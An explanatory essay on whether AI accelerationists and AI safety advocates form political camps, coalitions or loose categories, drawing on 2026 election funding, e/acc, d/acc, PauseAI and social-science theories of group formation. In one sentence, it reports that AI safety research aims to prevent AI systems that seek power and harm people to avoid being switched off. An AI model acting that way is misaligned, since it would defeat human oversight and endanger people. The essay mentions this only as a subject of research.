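# Are AI accelerationists and AI safety advocates political camps or loose collections of groups?

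## Who is called an accelerationist or an AI safety advocate

"Accelerationist" and "AI safety advocate" are common labels for opposite sides of the argument over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence, and under what restraint. In this argument, accelerationists want AI development sped up or freed from restraint, while AI safety advocates work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI through research, regulation or a halt to development. Both terms are older than the argument and have changed their meaning, and reporters and campaigners now apply them to people who may have little to do with one another.

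For example, much of the AI money in the US midterm elections of November 2026 went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give money to a candidate or work with a campaign. Transformer, a news site that covers AI politics, ran a public tracker that sorted the AI-focused committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Three days after the vote, Gage (2026) objected in *The AI Factions*, a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, that those labels "hide the factions".

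Her complaint is strongest when applied to the pro-safety side. One pro-safety network, Public First, relied heavily on Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which gave its nonprofit arm $40 million. Public First holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading developers. It backs candidates in both parties because it wants both to treat the issue as their own. The pro-safety label also covered Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Gage calls these groups AI populists because they object more to the people who control AI than to the technology. They want the Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry, and they want to make the industry's money a political liability, which would include Anthropic's $40 million if they applied that aim consistently.

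The pro-innovation label fits its committees tolerably well, but the opposing label fits badly. Most pro-innovation committees belong to the Leading the Future network, whose largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These committees want a single federal law that would stop US states from enforcing their own AI rules. Citation Needed's tracker, which groups committees by shared operatives, donors and transfers of money, lists them as one coordinated network.

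Transformer's split shows which way a committee's money pushes on regulation, but someone asking a different question would draw the line elsewhere. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic, OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz together as "Big AI", because they all have a stake in AI and spend money to influence how governments regulate it. This puts the chief funders of the two rival networks in the same group. Gage's six factions (Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists) are also an observer's classification, and she warns that relationships and positions shift quickly.

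### Two separate questions

People who speak of "the accelerationists" or "the AI safety movement" usually imply that the members of each group want the same things and work together to get them. This may or may not be true of each group. Some critics also hold that accelerationists and safety advocates, despite their quarrels, share one ideology. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, takes up an argument by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the AI safety movement to seven overlapping futurist ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres has extended the argument to the online accelerationists.

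Whether a label names an organised group is a separate question from whether two groups share an ideology. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe fought each other in organised parties but shared most of a creed, and thousands of people can hold much the same worldview without ever acting together. Donor records, joint campaigns and votes help show whether a label names an organised group. Whether two groups share an ideology depends on what they ultimately want and the beliefs that lead them to want it, so it proves little that they feud or that their founders read the same books.

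### Where the words came from

The novelist Roger Zelazny used the word "accelerationism" in *Lord of Light* in 1967, but it entered political theory as a criticism. Benjamin Noys, a professor at the University of Chichester, defined it in a 2010 book, according to *Accelerated Times?*, the university's record of his work. He was criticising certain philosophers of the 1970s who had wanted to speed up market forces until capitalism fell into crisis. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the word for their own left-wing programme of faster technological change. Noys responded with a second book against the idea.

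The word later moved even further from his meaning. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) describes a cultural movement that embraced technology as a way to reach a society after capitalism, and he finds that few people still claim the name in that sense. This postcapitalist meaning hardly fits the venture capitalists who funded Leading the Future. Noys sees the name surviving among some violent far-right extremists, who use it for attacks meant to hasten social conflict, and in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online pro-technology current that urges the fastest possible AI progress. The far-right usage has no bearing on AI policy.

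The founders of e/acc chose their name themselves. In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it to his followers; *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name was a jab at effective altruism (EA), according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. EA is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, and it is a large source of staff and money for AI safety work. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text by Beff Jezos, argued that markets find uses for new technology better than any central authority can, and set this view against what it called the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a human across the board. Beff Jezos also credited Nick Land, a British philosopher central to the older accelerationism,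 with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. Some of e/acc's doctrine therefore comes from the older accelerationism, though not from Srnicek and Williams's programme.

In a transcript of an online conversation, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the founder of e/acc recalls that before they had a doctrine, he and a few friends mocked effective altruists and AI safety, and "bonded over that". The New Atlantis likewise found e/acc surer of its enemies than of its aims. Yet its founders also said they supported work on making AI reliable and aligning it with human welfare. They rejected fear as the guide to policy, along with the people they accused of wanting control. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles, which signals sympathy but very little commitment.

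Coverage of the 2026 elections added more names for much the same donors and committees, and each name carries a judgement about them. The summary of *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), in *Time*, refers to "pro-acceleration groups". A spokesperson for Leading the Future said it was building a bench of "pro-innovation champions", as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). News reports have adopted "pro-innovation" as a neutral description. For example, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) contrasts "pro-innovation" groups with "pro-safety" ones. Public First described the network's losses as a blow to the industry's "anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). "Pro-innovation" is a particularly vague label because few candidates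 would call themselves anti-innovation.

People in the field of AI safety use the term for themselves. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), "AI safety" used to mean practical problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. By spring 2023 it had come to cover research on making AI systems obey their programmers' intentions, and on preventing systems that seek power and harm people to avoid being switched off. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field partly to safety engineering, the study of how accidents happen in complex technical systems, and dates its formal beginnings to the mid-2010s.

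Concern about catastrophe predates this change in usage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to it in 2005. Later, more people came to associate "AI safety" primarily with existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to definitions that centre on catastrophic or existential harm, and argue that the field should draw no sharp line between such harms and lesser ones. Their proposal would include many researchers who have never worried about extinction. Who counts as an "AI safety advocate" therefore depends on who is defining the field, even before considering what the advocates want done.

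Effective altruism accounts for part of the shift. The movement began with causes such as global poverty and later turned towards advanced AI, and donors close to it helped start research centres and training efforts. The largest of these donors was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former hedge-fund analyst Holden Karnofsky. Effective altruists and AI safety advocates overlap a good deal, but a researcher can work on AI safety, or take a grant from such a donor, without being an effective altruist.

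AI ethics is a separate field, though outsiders often confuse it with AI safety. Its researchers and campaigners study harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that AI safety treats making AI follow human values as a problem of control, while AI ethics treats it as a problem of justice. Many ethicists complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. They too want AI restrained, so they don't fit properly on a scale from accelerationists to safety advocates. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes an "AI-Ethics community" from an "AI-Safety community", but says it uses the names for convenience.

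The ruder labels come from opponents. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) call cautious people "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists), and one e/acc founder wrote of "apocalyptoids". "Doomer" has since become partly respectable. An NPR report carried by The Public's Radio used it, in quotation marks, for researchers who want to slow AI development. ITPro Today used it more narrowly, for people who have concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out human life, and listed them separately from the AI safety field. Readers therefore have to work out whether a speaker is describing a belief about extinction or expressing contempt for caution. "Decel" is even vaguer. The New Atlantis describes the typical decel, in e/acc usage, as a timid employee of a large technology company, quite possibly one that builds AI.

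Opponents can also group together people who disagree with each other. According to Prospect, Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" included both "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among its enemies. Andreessen may see these as a single obstacle, but an ethicist who thinks extinction talk is a distraction and a safety researcher who thinks extinction is the main issue would not expect to be counted as allies.

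### Camp, coalition or category

Labels like "accelerationist" and "AI safety advocate" can refer to a camp, a coalition or a category. Members of a camp share goals and demands, and knowingly act together. Leading the Future's committees resemble a camp in some ways, since they share donors and a demand for one federal law. It is harder to tell from campaign filings whether the donors also share goals, because some may want that law for investment returns and others because they hope for a post-human future.

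A coalition consists of actors who work for the same demand for different reasons. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, mentions an AI bill on which Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, took the same side, which doesn't imply that they share a philosophy. Coalitions can be effective and last for years, but their members cooperate only on the shared demand.

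A category is a set of people whom an observer groups by a common trait, such as left-handedness. Its members need not have any dealings with one another. Observers of AI politics have counted different numbers of categories. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three groups where most headlines had two. Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad* also has three: accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. ITPro Today had four, and Gage has six. One would expect categories to vary in number with the observer, but this variation is weak evidence against the existence of any camp, because observers can miscount real organisations too.

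What a voter can learn from a "pro-safety" committee's advertisement depends on whether the label names a camp, a coalition or only a tracker's category. If it names a camp, the voter can infer a fair amount about what the favoured candidate's backers will ask for later. If it names a coalition, the voter learns about one demand, and if it is only a tracker's category, the voter would need to look up the committee. Voters can't reliably infer the backers' demands from the candidate's party either. In Florida's 25th district, the pro-innovation network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First's Republican arm supported his opponent.

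Legislators who mistake a coalition for a camp may miscount votes, because their allies on a bill about children and chatbots may not support a bill on testing the most powerful models. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Innovation Council Action, a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to grade lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the grades to decide whom to support or oppose. A single grade makes most sense if lawmakers' opinions on different AI issues tend to go together. A member who wants data centres built faster but also wants strict disclosure rules for developers would get a score that describes neither view.

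Labels that journalists use can help create the division they describe. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) write of a "perceived conflict" between AI ethics and AI safety that continues to influence how debates over AI are framed. Reporters who need a quotation from each side will tend to find two sides, and they may not call a source who fits neither. Historians face a similar problem. One who searches the archives for "accelerationist" will find a left-wing manifesto from 2013, a physicist's Twitter account in 2022 and a super PAC in 2026, and will have to show from letters, funding and shared demands that these belong in the same history.

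## Setting the tests: what a group must share to count as a camp

Social scientists disagree about what makes people a group. Some look for contact between members and others for shared beliefs, so the same people can count as a group under one theory but not another. Together, the theories yield five questions to ask about the people a political label covers. Do they have the same goals? Do they make the same demands? Do they knowingly work together? Do they see themselves as one group? Do they stay together when that requires sacrifice?

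### Contact and identity

In *The concept of social movement*, the sociologist Mario Diani (1992) compared how leading scholars in four research traditions defined a social movement, and found that they agreed on more than they had noticed. He combined their definitions into a test, under which a social movement is a network of informal ties between several people, groups or organisations who take part in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity.

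To share an identity in this sense, members must think of themselves as part of something wider than their own organisation, and other people must see them that way too. Diani expects members to hold a wide range of views and allows for fights between factions, so a quarrel among AI safety advocates over whether to halt development wouldn't rule out a shared identity.

Under Diani's definition, people who have no contact with one another can't form a movement. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, two of the scholars he compared, had defined a movement in 1977 as a set of opinions and beliefs in favour of changing society. By that definition, a pollster could find a movement among people who had never met. Diani points out that McCarthy and Zald later paid more attention to the small settings in which people come together and organise.

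Diani's definition of a movement does not require street protest or loose organisation. Churches, trade union branches and professional lobbies can all belong to a movement if they have the ties and the shared identity, so a super PAC's paid consultants are not evidence against one. A single organisation is never a movement, however many members it has. Diani says scholars wrongly describe the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, as one. He also distinguishes movements from coalitions, whose partners coordinate because each expects to gain by it. They need not develop a common identity or keep working together after a particular conflict ends.

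### Beliefs and coordination

The political scientist Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework gives beliefs a larger role. It deals with policy disputes that combine clashing goals with technical disagreement, which makes it an obvious candidate for AI. In *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) sort beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs concern human nature, the ranking of values such as liberty and equality, and the proper role of government. People acquire most of them in childhood and rarely give them up. Policy core beliefs concern a whole field of policy, including how serious its problems are, what causes them and whose welfare counts. Secondary beliefs concern details such as budgets or the rules of one programme, and evidence changes them more easily. In AI policy, a general distrust of government would be deep core, and the view that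 advanced AI could kill everyone would be policy core. A preference for giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an accident would be secondary.

Sabatier's advocacy coalition consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their activity over time. They don't have to share deep core beliefs. For example, some conservatives who prefer markets almost everywhere support a good deal of regulation of water pollution because they accept that markets fail there. Such a coalition is closer than an alliance over one bill but looser than a camp, whose members also share ultimate goals.

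Agreement on details is much weaker evidence of a camp. Around Lake Tahoe, people who want land developed and people who want it preserved might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe, without being on the same side. Disagreement beneath a shared position can matter too. In a Californian dispute over marine reserves, recreational and commercial fishers united against the reserves but disagreed about what was causing the problem. Weible and Sabatier found that the two groups also differed in whom they worked with.

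Coordination can be strong, as when members carry out a common plan, or weak, as when they watch their allies and adjust their own work to fit. Sabatier and Weible expect weak coordination to be important where the law limits formal alliances. US election law limits such alliances between super PACs and candidates, so the lack of a joint plan is poor evidence that a super PAC and a candidate aren't on the same side.

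Edella Schlager, another political scientist, objected that users of the framework had taken coordination for granted. *Policy making and collective action* (Schlager, 1995) cites, as one example, a study of offshore oil leasing in the United States between 1969 and 1986. The study identified a coalition of environmental groups and a coalition of oil companies from the beliefs each side expressed. But it did not describe the members of either coalition acting together, and it attributed shifts in the federal agencies' positions to oil crises and changes of president.

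People with similar beliefs still have a reason to let others do the work. To explain when they cooperate anyway, Schlager borrowed a set of conditions from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how users of shared resources govern themselves. Cooperation is more likely when the members are few, trust each other and expect to deal with each other again, and when those who benefit also share the burden. By that standard, a few dozen donors and lobbyists are much more likely to form a camp than the thousands of people who have put "e/acc" in an online profile or who worry about extinction.

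Later researchers tested the assumed link between beliefs and coordination, and mostly found it. *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025) compared climate policy in nine countries. The more a country's institutions favoured majority rule over broad consensus, the more its political actors worked with like-minded partners, while those in consensus democracies worked more often with people they disagreed with. A joint campaign is therefore better evidence of shared beliefs in a country like Britain than in one like Switzerland. The United States is hard to place because its strong federalism doesn't fit the majoritarian type. Even in majoritarian countries, actors also sought out influential partners, and influence is a reason to work with someone whatever they believe.

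Sabatier's framework is awkward to apply to AI because the field is young. Sabatier and Weible study change over a decade or more, so an alignment that has lasted since 2023 could still be temporary. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) also note that researchers still know little about how people organise around a new issue, probably because those people's beliefs about policy haven't settled.

Opponents' accounts can't fill the gap. Sabatier and Weible describe a "devil shift", in which people see their opponents as more powerful, more wicked and less trustworthy than they probably are. This happens partly because people remember defeats better than victories. An accelerationist who says that a well-funded network of doomers runs AI policy may be right, as may a safety advocate who says the same of venture capitalists, but both would tend to believe it even if it were false.

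### Shared story lines

Maarten Hajer, a Dutch political scientist, required less of a group than Diani or Sabatier did. In a 1993 study of acid rain in Britain, quoted in Powerbase's *Discourse coalition*, he defined a discourse coalition as a set of story lines, the people who utter them, and the practices that fit them. A story line is a short account of what the problem is and what should happen. People can belong to the same discourse coalition without having met or sharing values.

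Vagueness can help such a coalition. Around the turn of the century, Dutch workers, employers and feminists, along with Socialist, Christian and Liberal parties, accepted a "life-course perspective" on social security, the idea that the system should fit how people want to divide their time between work, care, education and leisure. According to *Christians, Feminists, Liberals, Socialists, Workers and Employers*, the idea united them because each could interpret it differently. "America must not lose the AI race to China" could unite groups in AI policy in the same way. An investor can take it as a reason to remove regulation, and a safety advocate as a reason to stop selling China advanced chips.

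Discourse coalitions can nevertheless last. Markard (2021) studied coverage of Germany's struggle over coal in two daily newspapers from 2000 to 2020 and found an anti-coal coalition that stayed stable and consistent in its ideas, with climate change as its main argument.

Public statements can give a false picture of who works with whom. In *Complex coalitions* (2023), Malkamäki, Chen and colleagues grouped about a hundred Finnish organisations involved in climate politics, first by collaboration and similar survey answers, then by newspaper statements, and then by retweets. Between 2013 and 2016, the larger environmental organisations were in the same collaborating group as much of industry, several government agencies and the major political parties. Scientific organisations were in another, along with some business groups. In the newspapers, however, scientific and environmental organisations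 were on one side and most of the business groups that spoke were on another. Only about half of the organisations appeared in the newspaper debate, and the divide on Twitter was much sharper than in actual collaboration.

People who know the AI debate mainly from social media, where effective accelerationism began and much of the name-calling still happens, may misjudge which groups work together. Organisations that insult each other online may be negotiating the text of a bill together, and groups can repeat the same slogan without ever having spoken.

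### Ideologies, resemblances and categories

The political theorist Michael Freeden, in *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996), treats an ideology as an arrangement of political concepts. An ideology can't lose its core concepts without becoming something else, as liberalism would if it lost liberty. Adjacent concepts give the core a more definite meaning, and peripheral concepts connect it to particular times and policies. Liberals and socialists both value liberty and equality, but they define and rank them differently.

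Freeden would therefore look in texts for the ideas a writer treats as indispensable and for what the writer means by them. Finding the word "progress" in two manifestos wouldn't be enough. The claim that accelerationists and safety advocates share one ideology needs this kind of textual evidence.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) argues that a word can be useful even if the things it covers have no feature common to all of them. Board games, ball games and solitaire share no single feature that makes them games. Overlapping similarities connect them, much as build, eye colour and gait connect the members of a family. "Accelerationist" may well be such a word. It would then still have a meaning but be a poor basis for predictions. A venture capitalist may resemble a libertarian blogger in disliking regulation, and the blogger may resemble a futurist in hoping that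 machines will succeed humanity, yet the venture capitalist and the futurist may have nothing in common.

In "Ethnicity without Groups" (2002), the American sociologist Rogers Brubaker criticised "groupism", the habit of treating ethnic categories as if they were unified groups with interests and a will. Most of the action in ethnic conflicts is taken by parties, militias and governments, which claim to act for populations who may be divided or indifferent. People in a category can be more of a group at some times than at others, and organisations often try to unite them because they gain from speaking for a united people. Brubaker was writing about ethnic conflict, but his warning applies to any political label.

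When a newspaper reports that "the safety movement" opposed a bill, Brubaker would ask which organisations opposed it. He would also treat a leader's claim to speak for everyone under a label as an attempt to create a group, which might not succeed.

### Same demand, different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" in 1995 for cases in which people agree on what to do without agreeing why. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species because humans have duties to animals, and another because the species might yield a medicine. They can pass a law together without first agreeing on the reason. Similarly, judges can agree on a verdict while holding different theories of what free speech is for.

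*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed that AI researchers who emphasise present harms and those who emphasise long-term dangers agree on practical matters without settling their underlying disagreement. It recommends such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon. One precedent it cites is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters held very different views of where rights come from.

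Their AI examples show how different the reasons can be. Researchers concerned with the present and those concerned with the far future might both support restraint in publishing work that others could misuse, the first to prevent fraud and disinformation, the second to prevent the open development of far more advanced systems. Both might also want to limit the use of AI to steer what people see and believe, either to protect privacy and autonomy now or to stop one generation from permanently fixing its values in place. Stix and Maas add that activists, lawyers and institutions with both outlooks had already worked together for years on the issue of military AI.

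Sometimes the shared demand is too vague to commit anyone to anything. Stix and Maas warn that partners can end up agreeing only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", rather than on a real commitment such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also warn that these agreements can be brittle. Partners who have set aside their reasons for the demand may not know which new question will divide them until it comes up.

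### The five questions

The theories can lead to different conclusions about the same event. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The thousands of people who signed could count as a discourse coalition in Hajer's sense, since they publicly endorsed one account of the danger. They weren't an advocacy coalition in Sabatier's sense unless they also shared wider policy beliefs and kept working together. Diani would ask whether they thought of themselves as one side, and Freeden would read what they had written elsewhere. Brubaker would probably treat the signatories as a category and the institute as the body that acted.

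Elon Musk was one of the signatories, but in July of the same year he announced xAI, a company set up to build such systems. His signature alone would have been a poor guide to what he did next, so a usable test has to cover behaviour over time as well as statements.

People's ends are the outcomes they would choose if they got their way. Ends are the hardest thing to establish, because people can conceal them or never have thought them through. The best evidence is usually what people wrote before the current campaign or for a friendly audience. Companies' statements deserve less weight than those of campaign groups. In a hypothesis that Schlager reprints, Sabatier and his collaborator Hank Jenkins-Smith expected leaders of groups formed around a cause to have less freedom in the positions they express than leaders of groups formed around material interests. A company may keep all its shareholders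 after changing its mind about regulation, whereas a campaigner who abandons the cause loses the members.

A demand should be specific enough for a legislator to write into a bill, such as "one federal law that stops states from enforcing their own AI rules." "Innovation" is too vague to count. People who share a goal often make different demands. Of two people who want to prevent human extinction, one may want a ban on more powerful AI and the other a well-funded laboratory that builds it carefully.

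Evidence of deliberate coordination includes shared staff, transfers of money, joint plans, and the weaker form Sabatier describes, in which groups adjust their actions to each other. Surveys and network data can measure some of this. Two organisations that lobby for the same bill without regard to each other are not coordinating, even if they have the same combined effect as two that are.

Self-identification is easy to observe but can mislead. People can adopt a label lightly, as Andreessen and Tan did with "e/acc", or refuse one because it has become embarrassing while keeping the friends and funders that go with it. Diani makes shared identity a condition of any movement, but a camp requires only that its members know whom they are working with. Refusing the name therefore shouldn't count for much against clear evidence of joint work.

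The question about cost is most useful when it is unclear whether members share an end. Satoh and colleagues expect coalitions of convenience, whose members differ in their beliefs and goals, to be short-lived, and the test comes when the shared demand begins to hurt one of the partners. Leading the Future's donors, for instance, may want their federal law for profit or for a post-human future. If Congress attached a heavy tax on AI companies to the law, a donor who wanted profit would have good reason to leave the coalition, while a futurist might well stay. The test works only if the demand still serves the end but goes against the member's own interest, as it would here. If supporting a demand is merely expensive, people with quite different ends may keep paying because each still expects to gain.

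The answers on ends, demands and coordination settle the verdict:

| Same ends? | Same demands? | Knowing coordination? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Camp |
| No | Yes | Yes | Coalition |
| Yes | Yes | No | Category, though its members may share an ideology |
| No | Yes | No | Category |
| Yes or no | No | Yes or no | Category, which may contain smaller camps or coalitions |

The last row covers people who attend the same conferences, and perhaps share a worldview, but want different laws. Predicting what they will ask of a government still requires looking at the smaller groups among them. The verdict then becomes more or less secure depending on whether people identify themselves as members and how they act when the group's demand would harm them. A supposed camp that splits once its demand would harm some members was probably a coalition, although real camps split too.

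Whether a group counts as a camp is also a matter of degree, and the answer can change, so any verdict should say what date it applies to. Diani describes collective identity as the precarious result of bargaining between people with quite different beliefs, so partners who began with nothing in common except a bill may become a camp after ten years of working together.

### Two control cases

The questions must sort easy cases correctly to be useful on hard ones. Militant accelerationism, the far-right kind, is an easy case because it shares little more than a name with AI accelerationism. Its adherents are white supremacists who believe modern society is beyond saving and want to hasten its collapse, often through terrorism, so that white ethnostates can replace it. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 included a section on accelerationism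 in his manifesto.

Militant accelerationists and AI accelerationists have different goals, and on some practical matters they want opposite things. Militants promote attacks on the power grid, while AI companies are trying to buy as much electricity as they can. Nothing suggests that the two groups work together or regard each other as allies, so putting them in one category because they share a label is useless.

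A test based on intellectual ancestry would have wrongly grouped e/acc with far-right accelerationists, because both can trace part of their vocabulary to the philosopher Nick Land. The founder of e/acc credits him, and he is also one of the likelier sources from which the far right picked up the word "accelerationism".

Some militant accelerationists meet the tests much better when considered as a separate group. The Accelerationism Research Consortium (2024) describes the Active Club Network as small neofascist clubs in several countries that promote white brotherhood and prepare for war against an imagined "white genocide". Their accounts on different platforms link to one another, and members gather and coordinate on Telegram. That is good evidence of common ends and knowing coordination. Their demands are harder to assess, since the clubs don't lobby for laws and avoid overt violence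 to escape police attention. Other neo-Nazis on Telegram have dismissed accelerationism as ineffective, or even as a trick by their enemies. The clubs therefore have a better claim to be a camp than all the people on the far right who use the word "accelerationism" or move in the same circles.

PauseAI should pass easily. The campaign group began in the Netherlands in 2023, and its main published demand is an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Volunteers join under its name, form local groups and organise protests, so it meets the tests of coordination and self-identification. Their ends are a little less uniform, since some may fear extinction and others losing their jobs, but anyone joining can read the group's stated purpose of preventing catastrophe. They also give up their time without pay.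 A harder test of their unity would be a government offer of strict safety testing in return for dropping the call for a pause.

PauseAI therefore counts as a camp, though under Diani's definition a single organisation can't be a movement. PauseAI passing these tests doesn't show that AI safety advocates in general pass them, since many work for the companies that PauseAI wants to stop.

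## Sorting accelerationists by their aims and methods

PauseAI publishes its aims, but accelerationists have no equivalent statement, so comparing them requires looking at what particular writers, officials and firms have said they want. Most people called accelerationists fall into seven strands, which differ on the future of humanity, the role of government and open model weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model without asking its developer.

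### Two older theories of capitalism

Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes capitalism as a feedback loop in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other. Unlike a thermostat, which corrects any drift from its set temperature, this loop amplifies every change and so keeps speeding up. It has no purpose except its own growth, and humanity is "its temporary host, not its master". Land makes no policy demand and never argues that people should want this process, which he calls nihilistic. He suspects that public debate about the problem can only begin when it is too late to act, because deliberation takes time and acceleration leaves less and less of it.

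Srnicek and Williams wrote *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013) partly as an answer to Land, whom they accuse of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they argue, but only towards whatever makes a profit, which is why it has produced patent wars and slightly better gadgets instead of space travel and a shorter working week. They want to keep the infrastructure capitalism has built and run it for common ends, under public planning. One of their models is Project Cybersyn, the Chilean government's attempt in the early 1970s to manage industry through a computer network. In the medium term, they want to bring the media under popular control, rebuild working-class power, and set up institutions to develop a new left-wing ideology.

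Land replies that their distinction is artificial, because anything that reliably speeds up society is capital by definition. This makes his theory very hard to refute, because if a planned economy out-invented every market economy, he could call it capital too.

### Effective accelerationism and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, two pseudonymous founders of e/acc, published its founding notes in July 2022. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. They describe life as one such arrangement, intelligence as a way for life to find energy, and capitalism as a way to direct resources to the firms and states that make best use of them. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow.

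England's theory is contested, but even if it were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the existence of a physical tendency is not in itself a reason to promote it. A reader made this objection in a comment under the notes, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body will feed other living things. The founders could answer that growth is worth having for other reasons, such as keeping consciousness alive beyond Earth, but then those reasons would justify e/acc without the thermodynamics.

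The notes also contain an argument against central control that doesn't depend on the physics. Beff Jezos cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster the more its members vary in fitness. He argues that regulators work from simple models of a complex society and tend to suppress variety, so a regulated economy will adapt more slowly than a free one. This is a reasonable argument for letting firms experiment, but a weaker one for leaving dangerous experiments alone, since trial and error works only if someone survives the errors. Also, "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means success at reproducing, and a firm can likewise succeed by selling something harmful.

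Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) take what they like from it. Dodds interviewed two of them for *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer, believed that building AI carries out the thermodynamic will of the universe. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, said e/acc was about solving present problems with the wealth that progress creates, and he worried about clerical workers in Pakistan and Indonesia losing their jobs. Another supporter, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, welcomed e/acc as a continuation of the old extropian mailing lists, where futurists discussed mind uploading, nanotechnology and space.

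Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 borrows from e/acc but describes a different future. 404 Media noted that he linked to two of e/acc's anonymous leaders and used their language about decels. But he expects the human population to reach 50 billion and to keep growing on other planets, as Jones (2023) reported in *Fortune*. He wants technology to make goods cheap and plentiful, and he writes of medicine transformed by "joined human and machine intelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Meyer (2023) gave his verdict in his headline, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

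Andreessen's best-known argument is that slowing AI causes deaths. In a passage quoted by TechRadar, he lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and calls preventable deaths from a slowdown "a form of murder". A cautious person can accept that delay causes deaths and still favor it. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would, on average, save more of the people now alive than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by over 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75% of eight billion people is 60 million. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on the risk being very small, or on delay doing almost nothing to reduce it.

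### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade's delay does great harm. But he thinks AI is different from earlier technologies because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, and he doesn't believe the pursuit of profit will steer it well. He proposes "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants developers to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority.

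Buterin would be hard to classify if "accelerationist" and "safety advocate" were exclusive categories. He calls d/acc both a subspecies of e/acc and a rebranding of differential technology development, an idea from effective altruism about the order in which to develop helpful and harmful technologies. He thanked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, among others, for their comments.

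His policy proposals make this even harder. Safety advocates had objected that building defences takes decades, while superintelligent AI might be only a few years away. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin accepts that this is a strong objection and suggests two kinds of rule. The first is legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI that causes harm, and perhaps for the owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over. The second, which he would want if liability proved too weak, would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be made to stop working unless they received three signatures each week from international bodies. Few self-described accelerationists would accept such a control, while PauseAI's members might well welcome it.

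### Racing China and cutting regulation

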